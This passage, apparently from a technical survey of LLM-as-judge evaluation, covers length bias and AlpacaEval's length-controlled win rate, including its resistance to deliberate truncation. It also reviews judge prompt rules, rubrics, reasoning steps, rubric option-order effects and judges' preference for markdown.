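Khan and colleagues asked for 100-word arguments, but Claude sometimes exceeded the target by 70 words, so they rejected arguments shorter than 70 words or longer than 150. They generated three candidates for every argument they needed. If too few passed, they cut overlong ones to the limit, closed any quotation that the cut had broken, and marked the argument as truncated. This kept differences in length manageable, although one argument could still be twice as long as the other.

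The same limit would distort a benchmark of everyday use. If a model normally writes 400 words, its score on 100-word answers may not reflect what users get. A single limit also can't suit both a question with a one-word answer and a request for a detailed project plan.

Comparing only answers of similar length requires no new writing, but it can discard most of the data if one model usually writes more. The remaining questions may also be unusual. For example, a wordy model may match a concise one in length only on simple factual questions, so the result would show little about how the models compare on harder requests.

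*The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) suggests truncating answers to a fixed length before judging, which is riskier. In Soumik's truncated pairs, judges nearly always preferred the full answer, so cutting only the longer answer could turn its advantage from length bias into an almost certain loss. Even if the evaluator cuts both answers at the same point, one may lose its conclusion or the final result of a calculation.

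The guide also suggests instructing the judge to penalise unnecessary length. This takes little effort but may not be enough. Zheng and colleagues' standard prompt already included an instruction to ignore length. If they also used that prompt for the repeated-list test, the instruction did not stop Claude-v1 and GPT-3.5 from choosing the padded answer nearly every time. A stronger instruction could make the judge mark down complete answers. An evaluator can check for both problems by testing the instruction on padded and truncated pairs.

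### The length-controlled win rate

The best-known correction applied after judging comes from AlpacaEval, a benchmark of 805 instructions. A judge based on GPT-4 Turbo compares each model's answers with those of a fixed baseline model and gives the probability that the evaluated model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the raw win rate. AlpacaEval randomised the order of the answers from the start, but did not control for length, because its creators had found that people also preferred longer answers. Once AlpacaEval had a public leaderboard, developers could raise their scores by making their models write longer answers.

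Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024), in *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, proposed estimating what the win rate would be if the model's answers were as long as the baseline's. They use a logistic regression, which converts a sum of several terms into a probability:

P(*m* beats *b* on question *x*) = logistic[(θₘ − θ_b) + φ · tanh(*d* / SD) + (ψₘ − ψ_b) · γₓ]

Here *m* is the evaluated model, *b* is the baseline, and "logistic" is the function that turns a gap in strength into a probability in the Bradley–Terry model. The three terms are:

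- **Model:** θₘ − θ_b is the model's advantage over the baseline on the log-odds scale, apart from length and the particular question.
- **Length:** *d* is the length of the model's answer minus the length of the baseline's, and SD is the standard deviation of that difference over the questions. The coefficient φ measures how strongly the judge's preference depends on length in comparisons between these two models.
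- **Instruction:** γₓ measures how difficult the question is for the baseline, and ψₘ − ψ_b measures how much the model's results depend on that difficulty. This term makes the other estimates more precise.

The tanh function keeps the length feature between −1 and 1, so each further increase in length matters less. The feature is 0.76 for an answer one standard deviation longer than the baseline's, 0.96 at two standard deviations, and 0.995 at three.

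To correct the win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the length term to zero, keep the other two terms, and average the resulting probabilities over all the questions. Suppose the instruction term is zero, the model term is −0.4, the length coefficient is 1, and the model's answer is one standard deviation longer than the baseline's. The judge prefers the model's answer with probability

logistic(−0.4 + 0.76) = logistic(0.36) = 0.59

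Without the length term, the probability is

logistic(−0.4) = 0.40

If this case is typical of the benchmark, correcting for length lowers the model's win rate from 59% to 40%, which means the model appeared to beat the baseline only because it wrote more.

Dubois and colleagues fit the regression in two steps. They first estimate the difficulty of every question from all the models on the leaderboard. They then fit the other coefficients separately for each model, so adding a new model doesn't change the scores of the existing ones. An evaluator with only a few models has much less data for estimating question difficulty.

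The corrected score still behaves like a win rate. It lies between 0% and 100%, the baseline scores 50% against itself, and swapping the model and the baseline turns a score of 40% into 60%. Dividing a win rate by length does not preserve these properties. The regression can also include other features that might bias the judge, such as the presence of lists.

### What the correction did in 2024

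Dubois and colleagues tested the correction by asking models either to be as concise as possible or to give as much detail as possible. The table shows the win rates in percent.

| Model | Raw, concise | Raw, detailed | Corrected, concise | Corrected, detailed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo (the baseline model) | 22.9 | 64.3 | 41.9 | 51.6 |
| Mixtral 8x7B | 13.7 | 24.6 | 23.0 | 23.2 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023 version) | 9.4 | 23.2 | 21.6 | 33.8 |
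| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 24.4 | 18.2 | 30.3 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 7.4 | 12.8 | 15.8 | 22.0 |
| Alpaca 7B | 2.0 | 2.9 | 4.5 | 6.8 |

The correction narrowed the baseline model's gap from 41 points to about 10 and almost eliminated Mixtral's. It had much less effect on the others. Claude 2.1's gap shrank only from 15 points to 12, and GPT-3.5's grew slightly. This is partly because the correction raised these models' win rates, and the same difference in log-odds spans more percentage points as a low win rate rises toward 50%. In log-odds, Claude's gap fell by about 40%, from 1.16 to 0.67. Some of the remaining gap may be deserved, because a concise answer can omit useful information.

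The correction also changed the leaderboard rankings. The June 2023 version of GPT-4, whose answers were just over half as long as the baseline's, rose 20 places as its win rate went from 15.8% to 30.2%. A version of Mistral tuned on preference data, with answers 28% longer than the baseline's, fell eight places. The models that fell furthest were open models trained with human feedback, which fits the suspicion that some developers had exploited the judge's preference for length.

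Dubois and colleagues checked the corrected ranking against people's preferences by comparing it with Chatbot Arena, a website where users vote between answers from two anonymous models. The correction raised the rank correlation between the two leaderboards from 0.94 to 0.98 over 38 models. The bootstrap p-value for the improvement was 0.07, slightly above the usual threshold of 0.05. Chatbot Arena voters may also have a length bias of their own, so closer agreement with their votes does not necessarily mean a better measure of quality.

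### Deliberate truncation

A developer can try to exploit the correction by cutting a model's weak answers to a few characters. The regression may then attribute the model's losses to length. Suppose the uncut answers are about as long as the baseline's and win half of their comparisons, while the cut answers win only 2% of theirs. The regression can fit these results by estimating that the model is as good as the baseline but loses heavily when its answers are short. Setting the length term to zero then gives a corrected win rate of 50%.

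Dubois and colleagues reduce this problem with regularisation, adding a penalty to the regression that grows with the size of the length coefficient φ. This discourages a large φ, so the regression accounts for more of the losses by giving the model itself a lower value. The penalty is weak enough to have almost no effect on the scores of ordinary models.

They tried the attack on answers from GPT-4. The truncated answers had a raw win rate of 3.7%, which the correction without the penalty raised to 25.9%. Adding the penalty reduced this to 12.2%. The attack still gained 8.5 points from the correction, but it wasn't worthwhile for GPT-4, because each of the four GPT-4 versions in their results had a corrected win rate of at least 30.2% with normal answers.

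They also tested two simpler corrections that others had proposed. The length-normalised win rate divides the raw win rate by a function of the average difference in length. The length-balanced win rate averages the win rate on questions where the model's answer is longer than the baseline's and the win rate on questions where it is shorter. In the table, sensitivity to prompting is the variation in win rate across concise, standard and detailed prompts, relative to the average.

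| Score | Correlation with Chatbot Arena | Sensitivity to prompting | Gain from truncation attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| Raw win rate | 0.94 | 26% | 0.0 points |
| Length-controlled | 0.98 | 10% | 8.5 points |
| Length-normalised | 0.96 | 15% | 3.6 points |
| Length-balanced | 0.95 | 15% | 40.8 points |

The length-balanced score is easy to exploit because each group counts equally, however few questions it contains. If a developer shortens 95 of 100 answers and loses with all of them, but wins with the other five, which are longer, the raw win rate is 5%. The length-balanced score is 50%, the average of the two groups' win rates of 0% and 100%. Length normalisation resists this attack better than the regression, but it performs slightly worse on the other two measures and its result is not a true win rate.

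### When length and model can't be separated

The regression can estimate the effect of length only if the difference in length varies enough between questions, with the model writing much more than the baseline on some and about as much or less on others. Statisticians call this requirement positivity. D'Oosterlinck, Xu and colleagues (2024) point out in *Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* that AlpacaEval does not check whether it holds.

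Suppose a model's answers are 900 characters longer than the baseline's on average, with a standard deviation of 300. Dividing the difference by the standard deviation gives 3 for a typical answer, and between 2 and 4 for most answers. The tanh maps these values to between 0.96 and 1. The length feature is therefore nearly the same for most questions, and the regression can estimate little more than the sum of the model term and φ.

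If that sum is 0.36, at least three explanations fit the verdicts almost equally well:

| Model term | Length coefficient φ | Raw win rate | Corrected win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.36 | 0 | 59% | 59% |
| −0.64 | 1 | 59% | 35% |
| −1.64 | 2 | 59% | 16% |

When a model's answers are always long, it is hard to separate the effect of their length from the effect of their quality, and more questions of the same kind would barely help. The extra penalty on φ, the length coefficient, favours attributing the model's wins to quality, which leaves the raw win rate uncorrected. The correction could therefore do least for such a model.

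D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suspect that something like this happened in their own results. After they trained Llama-3-8B-Instruct on a stronger model's answers, Llama's answers became 1,883 characters longer on average, and its length-controlled win rate on AlpacaEval rose by 7.0 points. On MixEval-Hard, a benchmark whose questions have known answers, its best improvement was 2.5 points on one version and 5.1 on another. A differently trained model improved more on MixEval-Hard, by 7.7 and 6.0 points, but gained only 5.1 points on AlpacaEval.

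The comparison suggests, but doesn't prove, that length caused the difference. The two benchmarks measure different abilities, and some models in the same study became far wordier without scoring high. One wrote about 12,700 characters more than before, and its length-controlled win rate fell by 22 points. The safest conclusion is that the corrected score is unreliable for a model that always writes much more than the baseline.

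An evaluator can check for this by counting the questions on which the model's answer is no longer than the baseline's. If there are few or none, D'Oosterlinck and colleagues suggest prompting the model for some shorter answers. Those answers would provide the missing comparisons, though the new prompt may also change their content.

### When the extra length contains useful content

A long answer may win because it is more complete, and the regression can't distinguish this from length bias. Suppose a model answers half of the questions more fully than the baseline, using more words, and a judge with no length bias prefers those answers 90% of the time. On the other half, the model's answers are as long and as good as the baseline's, so it wins 50% of the time. Its raw win rate is 70%. Because the model wins more than half the time only when its answers are longer, the regression attributes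 the extra wins to length and gives a corrected win rate of 50%.

The 50% figure may be right if the evaluator wants to know how the models would compare with the same amount of space, because the model with the longer answers might have had to leave out the additional content. But it is misleading if the evaluator wants to know which model's answers serve users better. Dubois and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the evaluator is asking the first question.

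*Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* (2026) describes an earlier analysis that divided the win rate into a part that does not depend on length and a part that depends on how much information the answer contains. The analysis concluded that longer answers win mainly because they contain more information. If so, removing the effect of length also removes much of the advantage that comes from useful content, which could affect many comparisons.

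Separating length bias from a preference for extra content requires evidence about content. *Penalizing Length* (2025), which studies automatic scores for translations, tests the effect of adding correct content separately from the effect of using more words for the same content. Soumik's pairs make a similar distinction for judges. If a judge has no preference for padded answers but often chooses longer ones in the evaluation, the extra content is a more likely explanation than length bias, and correcting for length could do more harm than good. The case for correction is stronger if the judge strongly prefers padded answers.

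An evaluator can also measure redundancy directly. *Do Chatbot LLMs Talk Too Much?* describes ConCISE, a metric that uses compressed versions of an answer and a judge that checks whether they preserve its meaning. An answer that can lose half its words without losing information is probably padded. But the check depends on another language model, which may miss a detail that matters to the reader.

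### How researchers use the correction now

Length control remains standard on AlpacaEval. *Pinned and Still Unstable* (September 2026) notes that the official leaderboard still ranks models by length-controlled win rate. *SP^2DPO* (2026) uses the official procedure to evaluate a method for training models on preferences. *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) applies the same kind of regression to judging how well answers suit individual users. Dubois and colleagues had tested the method only on AlpacaEval's relatively simple English instructions with one judge prompt, so using it elsewhere requires checking its assumptions again.

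The correction is particularly useful for testing whether length could explain a surprising result. In *Pinned and Still Unstable*, three judges preferred Qwen3-Next-80B to the larger Qwen3-235B, contradicting the ranking that the researchers were trying to reproduce. Next-80B also wrote longer answers, so length bias was an obvious possible explanation, but the model still won with all three judges under two versions of length control. The paper concludes that length doesn't explain the result, which is reasonable if the relative length of the two models' answers varied enough for the regression to work.

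*The Delta Learning Hypothesis* (2025) offers a less certain explanation for a low score. It compares a model trained on preferences labelled by GPT-4o with one trained using a simple rule that the larger model's answer is better. The model trained on GPT-4o's labels did worse than expected on AlpacaEval, and its answers were about 200 characters longer than the other model's. The researchers think that these labels taught the model to write more and that the length correction then lowered its score.

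A length correction is supposed to remove the benefit of extra length, not penalise it. Two models that are equally good apart from length should have the same corrected win rate. If the longer one scores lower, either its answers are worse for their length or the correction has removed credit for useful content. Comparing the raw and corrected win rates would show whether the correction caused the drop, but not which explanation is right.

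Evaluators should therefore publish both win rates, the average length of each model's answers, and the share of questions on which the model wrote more than the baseline. If the two win rates favour different models, people can compare a sample of the answers and decide whether the extra text is useful.

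## Giving the judge rules, rubrics and reasoning steps

Evaluators can also try to correct a judge by adding to its prompt, which usually costs less than running extra comparisons and works with any model. Suppose a user asks, "In one sentence, why does the Moon have phases?" Answer X correctly explains in one sentence that we see varying amounts of the Moon's sunlit half. Answer Y is two polished paragraphs about the Earth's shadow crossing the Moon, which causes lunar eclipses, not phases. An evaluator could add any of the following to the prompt.

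| Addition | Example | What it gives the judge |
|---|---|---|
| Request | "Do not let the order of the answers affect your verdict." | The name of a bias |
| Rule of priority | "First check whether each answer does what the user asked. Consider style and detail only if both do." | Which quality comes first |
| Rubric | "Score each answer from 1 to 5 for accuracy, completeness and clarity, then choose the better one." | A list of qualities to check |
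| Reference answer | "A correct answer: the phases depend on how much of the Moon's sunlit half faces us." | Knowledge, if the reference is right |
| Demand for reasoning | "Compare the answers step by step, then give your verdict on the last line." | Room to work before deciding |

Y is not the single sentence requested, and its explanation is false. The rule of priority gives the judge a reason to reject Y even if the judge believes the explanation. If Y were a single sentence, a judge that believed the explanation would need the reference answer to reject Y.

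### Asking the judge not to be biased

Wang and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT to ignore the order of the answers, but it still strongly favoured the second slot when it compared its own answers with Vicuna-13B's. Even when it compared Vicuna-13B with the clearly weaker Alpaca-13B, its verdict changed with the order on 52.5% of questions. The request did not remove the bias, but it may have reduced it, since the experiment did not test the judge without the request.

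*Am I More Pointwise or Pairwise?* (Xu, Hirasawa and colleagues, 2026) tested whether asking judges to ignore the order of options reduces position bias. The judges read one answer and chose its score from a list of described options, and the researchers measured how strongly each position in the list attracted choices. The request left the bias at 99% of its original strength.

Asking judges to avoid position bias can also make it worse. In *LLM Judges Are Unreliable*, Padolsey describes tests for the Collective Intelligence Project, an AI governance non-profit. Across eight models, the judges picked the second answer about 61% of the time. When the answers were labelled (A) and (B), an instruction to avoid position bias raised the preference for the second answer by more than 5 percentage points. The instruction had different effects with other labels. In one setup where the choices had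 been more balanced, it led judges to pick A only 26.6% of the time. Padolsey gives no sample sizes, so the exact figures deserve some caution.

These results are not very surprising, since a request to avoid position bias does not specify which slot to mark down, or by how much. An evaluator who wants to keep such a request should run the swap test with and without it, using the same labels as in the real evaluation.

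### Rules that set priorities

Zeng and colleagues tested a short list of rules on LLMBar. The first is that the judge should put following the instruction ahead of helpfulness, accuracy, level of detail and harmlessness. The second is that an answer should contain neither more nor less than the user asked for. The third is that the judge should be objective and remember that either answer is equally likely to be better.

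The table shows GPT-4's accuracy with no rules, with the rules, and with two additions described below. GPT-4 gave its verdicts without explanations.

| LLMBar pairs | Number | Plain prompt | Rules | Rules, questions and reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural | 100 | 93.5% | 95.5% | 96.0% |
| Wrong answer responds to a similar instruction from the same dataset | 134 | 64.2% | 78.7% | 85.4% |
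| Wrong answer responds to a similar instruction written by GPT-4 | 92 | 76.6% | 86.4% | 89.7% |
| Wrong answer is a deliberately unhelpful one by GPT-4 | 47 | 76.6% | 77.7% | 72.3% |
| Pairs written by hand | 46 | 75.0% | 80.4% | 83.7% |
| Average of the five groups | | 77.2% | 83.7% | 85.4% |

On the four adversarial groups, the rules raised average accuracy from 73.1% to 80.8%. The largest gains came on pairs where the wrong answer responds to a different instruction. The plain prompt lacks the first rule and doesn't define "better", so a judge could reasonably choose a fluent, informative answer to a slightly different question.

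There was almost no gain on the deliberately unhelpful answers, which do respond to the right instruction. In one of these pairs, the user asks for a nickname. The wrong answer is "Sure, your new nickname is 'Nickname'", and the right one asks the user for an interesting fact to base a nickname on. A judge that applied the first rule literally might well choose the wrong answer, because it supplies a nickname.

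The rules also corrected errors that order swapping cannot detect. GPT-4's accuracy and consistency imply that it was wrong in both orders on about 18% of pairs with the plain prompt and about 12% with the rules. Its consistency rose only from 90.6% to 91.8%, so the third rule can't have reduced position bias much.

Zeng and colleagues write that rules almost always improve accuracy, but ChatGPT is an exception. Its average accuracy fell from 41.4% with the plain prompt to 40.8% with the rules, although its consistency rose from 56.7% to 63.3%. It became consistently right on about 3% more of the pairs and consistently wrong on about 4% more. The researchers selected LLMBar's pairs in a way that put ChatGPT at a disadvantage, but a rule still does little for a judge that cannot determine whether an answer follows the instruction.

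GPT-4's gain also depends on how the researchers labelled LLMBar. They defined the better answer as the one that follows the instruction, and the first rule gives the judge that definition. On MT-Bench and two other sets of human preferences, the plain prompt and the most elaborate one performed similarly. Zeng and colleagues interpret this as a sign that LLMBar separates good judges from bad ones better than those datasets do. Another possible explanation is that the rules help less when the labels reflect other priorities. For example, people who vote on chat answers may like a useful extra tip, which the second rule counts as a fault. Evaluators should therefore write rules that match the purpose of their evaluation rather than copy LLMBar's by default.

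### Questions and references for each pair

General rules don't specify what a particular instruction requires, so Zeng and colleagues had the judge write up to three questions about the instruction before comparing the answers. For an instruction to give three tips for staying healthy, GPT-4's questions were whether the answer contains exactly three tips, whether the tips are relevant and beneficial, and whether the answer avoids additional advice. The judge then received these questions along with the two answers.

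They also tried reference-guided grading, which Zheng and colleagues proposed earlier in 2023. The judge first answers the instruction itself, and the evaluator then adds that answer to the comparison prompt as a reference. One advantage is that the judge writes its own answer before reading one that may be persuasive but wrong.

With the rules already in the prompt, adding questions raised GPT-4's average accuracy from 83.7% to 84.2%, adding a reference raised it to 85.2%, and adding both raised it to 85.4%. The rules account for 6.5 points of the total 8.2-point gain and need no extra calls. Questions and references each need one more call per instruction, although an evaluator can reuse the result for every pair of answers to that instruction. The additions mattered more for ChatGPT, whose accuracy improved with the full combination but not with the rules alone.

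On the deliberately unhelpful answers, GPT-4 did slightly worse with the full combination than with the rules alone. The difference is only about five verdicts out of 94, so it may be due to chance, but it fits the idea that questions written by the judge can only test for faults it identified beforehand.

A self-written reference has the same weakness. A judge that thinks the Earth's shadow causes the Moon's phases will put this error into its reference, which Zeng and colleagues' prompt then describes as the work of a strong AI assistant. This could make a wrong verdict more likely than having no reference. For questions the judge often gets wrong, the reference should come from a person, a program that can check the answer, or a stronger model. A reference is less useful for an open-ended request, such as a travel blog post, because a good answer may look nothing like the reference.

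### Rubrics with separate scores

A rubric makes the judge consider several qualities but may not specify which matters most. Soumik's *Judging the Judges* tested a rubric with five criteria: accuracy, relevance, completeness, clarity and depth of reasoning. The judge scored each from 1 to 5 and gave its verdict separately, so the verdict didn't have to match the totals. The table shows agreement with the labels under this rubric and under a prompt that required step-by-step analysis before the verdict.

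| Judge | MT-Bench, plain | MT-Bench, rubric | MT-Bench, reasoning | LLMBar, plain | LLMBar, rubric | LLMBar, reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 66.0% | 66.2% | 83.5% | 84.0% | 83.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 60.0% | 65.2% | 74.0% | 74.0% | 87.0% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 64.0% | 65.4% | 73.4% | 71.9% | 76.4% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 65.0% | 67.2% | 66.0% | 66.5% | 58.5% | 70.5% |
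| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 65.5% | 65.5% | 80.0% | 82.0% | 83.0% |

On MT-Bench, the rubric changed agreement by −1.0 to +2.2 points, too little to distinguish from chance with 400 pairs. On LLMBar, it lowered Llama's accuracy by 8 points. That loss is statistically significant on its own but not after Soumik corrects for the number of comparisons.

LLMBar's question about the surface area of a cube with side 4 shows how a rubric can lead to the wrong answer. A judge might reasonably give these scores:

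| Criterion | "96" | Explanation of the formula, with no result |
|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 5 | 5 |
| Relevance | 5 | 4 |
| Completeness | 3 | 4 |
| Clarity | 5 | 5 |
| Depth of reasoning | 1 | 5 |
| Total | 19 | 23 |

None of the scores is absurd, but the answer that never calculates the area wins by four points. Soumik's tables don't show the scores for individual criteria, so it is unclear whether Llama's errors arose this way. An evaluator can guard against the problem by making one criterion a requirement, so that an answer that doesn't do what the user asked loses regardless of its other scores. The evaluator can also have a script decide the verdict by applying fixed weights to the scores. In both cases, the evaluator has to decide which quality matters most, a decision the plain rubric leaves to the judge.

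### Order effects inside a rubric

A rubric can also introduce a new position bias. If the prompt describes each score from 1 to 5, choosing a score resembles answering a multiple-choice question, and the judge may favour options at certain positions in the list. Xu and colleagues tested this with six open models as judges and four datasets, showing the judge one answer at a time.

A judge may give some scores more often than others, so moving the options around is not enough to measure its bias toward certain places in the list. The researchers therefore used balanced permutations. They started with the order 1, 2, 3, 4, 5, then moved the first option to the end to get 2, 3, 4, 5, 1, and so on through all five rotations. They did the same with the reversed list. Each score appears exactly twice in every place across these ten lists, so a judge that gave every answer a 4 would choose each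 place 20% of the time. A clear departure from 20% shows a preference for a place.

The table shows results for SummEval, a set of news summaries scored by human experts. The last column shows how much the judge's correlation with the experts' scores changed when the researchers averaged over the ten balanced lists instead of ten readings of the usual list.

| Judge | Chose the option listed first | Chose the option listed last | Change in correlation |
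|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-OSS-20B | 27.8% | 16.8% | +0.083 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 20.3% | 21.1% | +0.018 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 20.9% | 23.7% | +0.050 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | 18.4% | 22.9% | +0.011 |
| Gemma-3-12B | 21.6% | 24.3% | +0.035 |
| Gemma-3-27B | 11.5% | 31.4% | +0.027 |

GPT-OSS-20B favoured the first option and Gemma-3-27B the last, so no single order would suit every judge. Balancing produced a statistically significant improvement in the correlation in 8 of 12 comparisons over SummEval and a set of short stories, and never significantly reduced it. Xu and colleagues conclude that balancing helps when the judge is strongly biased without it, but a stronger bias did not always mean a larger gain. On SummEval, Qwen3.5-9B gained more than Gemma-3-27B despite a much weaker bias.

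Ten random orders worked about as well as ten balanced ones. Averaging over three balanced orders gave 70% of the improvement and averaging over five gave 87%, while ten readings of the list in its usual order gave only 8%. Adding worked examples for both ends of the scale to the rubric reduced the bias to 66% of its original strength, but describing the same options in running prose raised it to 121%. For most judges, the bias was weaker with three or five options than with two or nine.

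The order of the criteria also affects the scores. When one prompt asked for scores on several criteria, moving a criterion changed its score significantly in 58 of 60 tests. The largest difference was 0.8 points on a five-point scale, between Qwen3.5-9B's average scores for one criterion in its highest-scoring and lowest-scoring positions. Padolsey found a smaller effect in the same kind of test, where clarity scored about 3.5% lower when it came last.

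These shifts matter most when they move some answers' scores more than others, because they can then change which answer ranks first. When Xu and colleagues ranked four answers to the same prompt, the top answer under the balanced orders differed from the top answer under the usual order on 15% to 41% of prompts. Some of these differences may come from ties, since whole-number scores from a single order will often leave two answers level, and averaging over several orders separates them. Even GPT-OSS-120B, the least biased judge, had a different top answer on 21% to 38% of prompts, so a systematic preference for one place can't be the only cause.

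An evaluator who already judges every pair in both orders can shuffle the rubric's order between the two calls without making any extra calls. But a changed verdict could then come from either the answers' order or the rubric's, so the swap test itself should keep the rubric's order fixed.

### Reasoning before the verdict

Each token can depend only on earlier text, so if a judge writes "B" before its explanation, the explanation justifies the choice but cannot have influenced it.

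Wang and colleagues tested this by changing the prompt to ask for the explanation before the scores instead of after them. GPT-4's agreement with the human majority rose from 52.7% to 56.5%, and ChatGPT's from 44.4% to 52.6%, at about the same cost. With only 80 questions, that is about three more correct results for GPT-4 and six or seven for ChatGPT. The request to ignore the order of the answers was part of the request for an explanation, so it also moved ahead of the scores, and the gain may not come from the reasoning alone.

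They then had the judge write several explanations for the same pair, each followed by its own scores, and averaged the scores. They call this multiple evidence calibration. Three explanations raised GPT-4's agreement to 58.7%. The judge can process the prompt once for several explanations, so three cost $3.19 for the whole set, compared with $2.00 for one. Order swapping is still needed because this method does not remove the slot effect.

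More recent results are mixed. In Soumik's experiments, requiring step-by-step analysis raised Claude Sonnet 4's accuracy on LLMBar from 74.0% to 87.0%, by far the largest gain. The plain prompt already asked for some reasoning, so the gain reflects a stricter demand for it. But much of the gain may come from Claude declaring fewer ties. On MT-Bench, the stricter prompt cut Claude's ties from 24% of pairs to 4%. Every tie on LLMBar counts as an error, while guessing would get about half of those pairs right. If Claude's ties also fell by 20 points on LLMBar, guessing alone would explain 10 of the 13 points gained.

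The other four judges gained between 0 and 4 points on LLMBar and no more than 2 on MT-Bench, and none of these gains were statistically significant. Soumik recommends step-by-step reasoning as the default for an unfamiliar judge, but the evidence for this is weak, especially since the same prompt increased most judges' preference for padded answers.

The drop in GPT-4's accuracy on LLMBar when it had to explain its verdicts occurred in all five groups of pairs. Zeng and colleagues observed that the explanations often favoured the more superficially appealing answer. This is plausible because a judge can find more to praise in a long, polished wrong answer than in a correct answer of one number. Having several copies of GPT-4 discuss each pair in different roles didn't solve the problem either. With the rules in the prompt, this method reached 81.5% accuracy, compared with 83.7% for a single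 verdict without an explanation.

The judge's size may explain some of the disagreement. Wang, Zhang and Choi compared prompts with and without a brief explanation, averaging the judge's probabilities over both orders. They also tried asking the judge to score each answer, with no explanation, instead of choosing between them.

| Judge and test set | Choice after explanation | Choice only | Two scores only |
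|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, RewardBench | 88.6% | 90.5% | 87.6% |
| GPT-4o, MT-Bench | 87.3% | 85.9% | 86.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, RewardBench | 74.2% | 68.6% | 76.8% |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MT-Bench | 80.0% | 76.5% | 81.2% |
| Mistral-7B, RewardBench | 63.9% | 59.1% | 71.0% |
| Mistral-7B, MT-Bench | 73.5% | 65.5% | 80.4% |
| Prometheus-2-7B, RewardBench | 69.7% | 48.8% | 70.8% |
| Prometheus-2-7B, MT-Bench | 75.4% | 33.4% | 80.9% |

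The three small judges chose much better after writing an explanation, while GPT-4o improved on one test set and got worse on the other. But all three small judges did better still when they scored both answers instead. Wang, Zhang and Choi suggest that scoring each answer serves as an intermediate reasoning step. An evaluator with a small judge could therefore try having it score both answers before asking for written explanations.

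They also found that explanations made severe position bias more common. One likely reason is that writing an explanation tends to commit the judge to one side, as it did with GPT-4o. Without an explanation, a judge that slightly favors whichever answer comes first might give that answer a probability of 60%, and averaging over both orders could still reveal a small preference for one of the answers. If the judge writes an explanation that starts by praising the first answer and then argues for it, the probability may rise to 99% in both orders, and averaging would reveal almost no preference.

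### Judges that reason by default

Reasoning models are trained to work through a problem at length before they answer, so they reason before giving a verdict even if the evaluator doesn't ask them to. Two of them, o4-mini and DeepSeek-R1, did well in the position test described earlier, but that test did not separate the effect of reasoning from general ability.

A better test is to change the amount of reasoning within one model. Xu and colleagues did this with the GPT-OSS models, which can be set to low, medium or high reasoning effort. They used a chi-squared statistic to measure how unevenly the judge chose positions in the list of score options. A value above 9.5 is unlikely to be due to chance. On the short stories, GPT-OSS-20B's value fell from 151 at low effort to 43 at medium, then rose to 58 at high, so the judge still clearly preferred some positions at every setting. Higher effort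 also did not reliably bring the scores closer to those of human raters. The experiment concerns score options, so an evaluator comparing pairs would have to repeat it with a swap test at each setting.

### Matching the addition to the error

Reading a sample of wrong verdicts can help an evaluator decide what to add to the judge's prompt. If the judge gives credit for detail that the user never asked for, it probably needs a rule about what to prioritize. If its explanation repeats a false claim from the worse answer, it lacks knowledge and needs a reliable reference answer. A rule to put accuracy first won't help in that case, because the judge already treats the claim as accurate.

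Position bias rarely shows up in the judge's explanations. For example, GPT-4 cited only the content of the Japanese etiquette lists in its two conflicting explanations. A rule can change how the judge weighs the reasons it considers, but the judge can't apply the rule to a preference it doesn't consider. The evaluator has to find such preferences by swapping the answers or changing one feature at a time.

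The sample should also include verdicts that were right before the change, since the change can make some of them wrong. Soumik's rubric raised Llama's agreement by 2 points on MT-Bench but lowered it by 8 on LLMBar, so a test on MT-Bench alone would have made the rubric look like an improvement.

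## Biases toward formatting and toward the judge's own answers

Swapping the order of two answers can't correct a judge's preference for formatting or for its own answers. Headings may also make an answer easier to use, and a judge's own answers may be better than its competitors', so correcting for these preferences can remove credit for quality along with the bias.

### How strongly judges prefer markdown

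The table shows the formatting scores from Soumik's *Judging the Judges*. Each score is the share of verdicts for markdown minus the share for prose with the same content, averaged over both answer orders.

| Topic | Gemini 2.5 Pro | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Claude Sonnet 4 | Llama 3.3 70B | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics and reasoning | +1.00 | +0.95 | +1.00 | +0.25 | +0.35 |
| Coding | +0.85 | +0.85 | +0.90 | +0.40 | −0.15 |
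| Factual questions | +0.90 | +0.80 | +1.00 | +0.70 | +0.40 |
| Instruction following | +0.80 | +0.60 | +0.50 | +0.55 | +0.35 |
| Creative writing | +0.25 | +0.40 | 0.00 | +0.10 | −0.45 |
| All topics | +0.76 | +0.72 | +0.68 | +0.40 | +0.10 |

Four of the five judges clearly preferred markdown overall, while GPT-4o was close to neutral. Each topic has only ten pairs, so small differences between topics mean little. But every judge's score was at least 0.40 higher on factual questions than on creative writing.

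GPT-4o's result doesn't hold for GPT-4o-mini, which chose the markdown version in 100% of pairs with equal content in *When Can You Debias an LLM Judge?* (Xu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026). (This is a different team from the one that tested the order of rubric options.) All of these judges date from 2025 or earlier, so an evaluator using a newer one should repeat the test.

The judges may share this preference because they learned from similar text. *The Last Fingerprint* (2026) notes that much of the best-organised writing online, such as software documentation, uses markdown. Models trained on it could learn to associate markdown with quality. This is a conjecture, and no precise public estimates exist of how much training text is in markdown.

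### Whether readers share the preference

If readers also like markdown, part of the judges' preference for it is legitimate. *MDEval* (2025), a benchmark of how well models use markdown, treats good structure as part of a good chatbot answer because structure highlights key points and sets off code. Soumik's results by topic fit this view, since the preference was weakest on creative writing, where headings and lists are least useful.

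To compare judges with people, Soumik and a volunteer each chose between the two versions of 30 answers. One preferred markdown on 63% of pairs and the other on 50%. On the same pairs, Gemini 2.5 Pro chose markdown 97% of the time, Gemini 2.5 Flash 90%, Claude 83%, Llama 73% and GPT-4o 53%. Soumik concludes that the preference is bias in every judge except GPT-4o.

Two people can't represent readers in general. Soumik gives a margin of error of about 13 points, which accounts for the number of verdicts but not for differences between readers. He also knew what the study was testing, and anyone can see which version has the headings.

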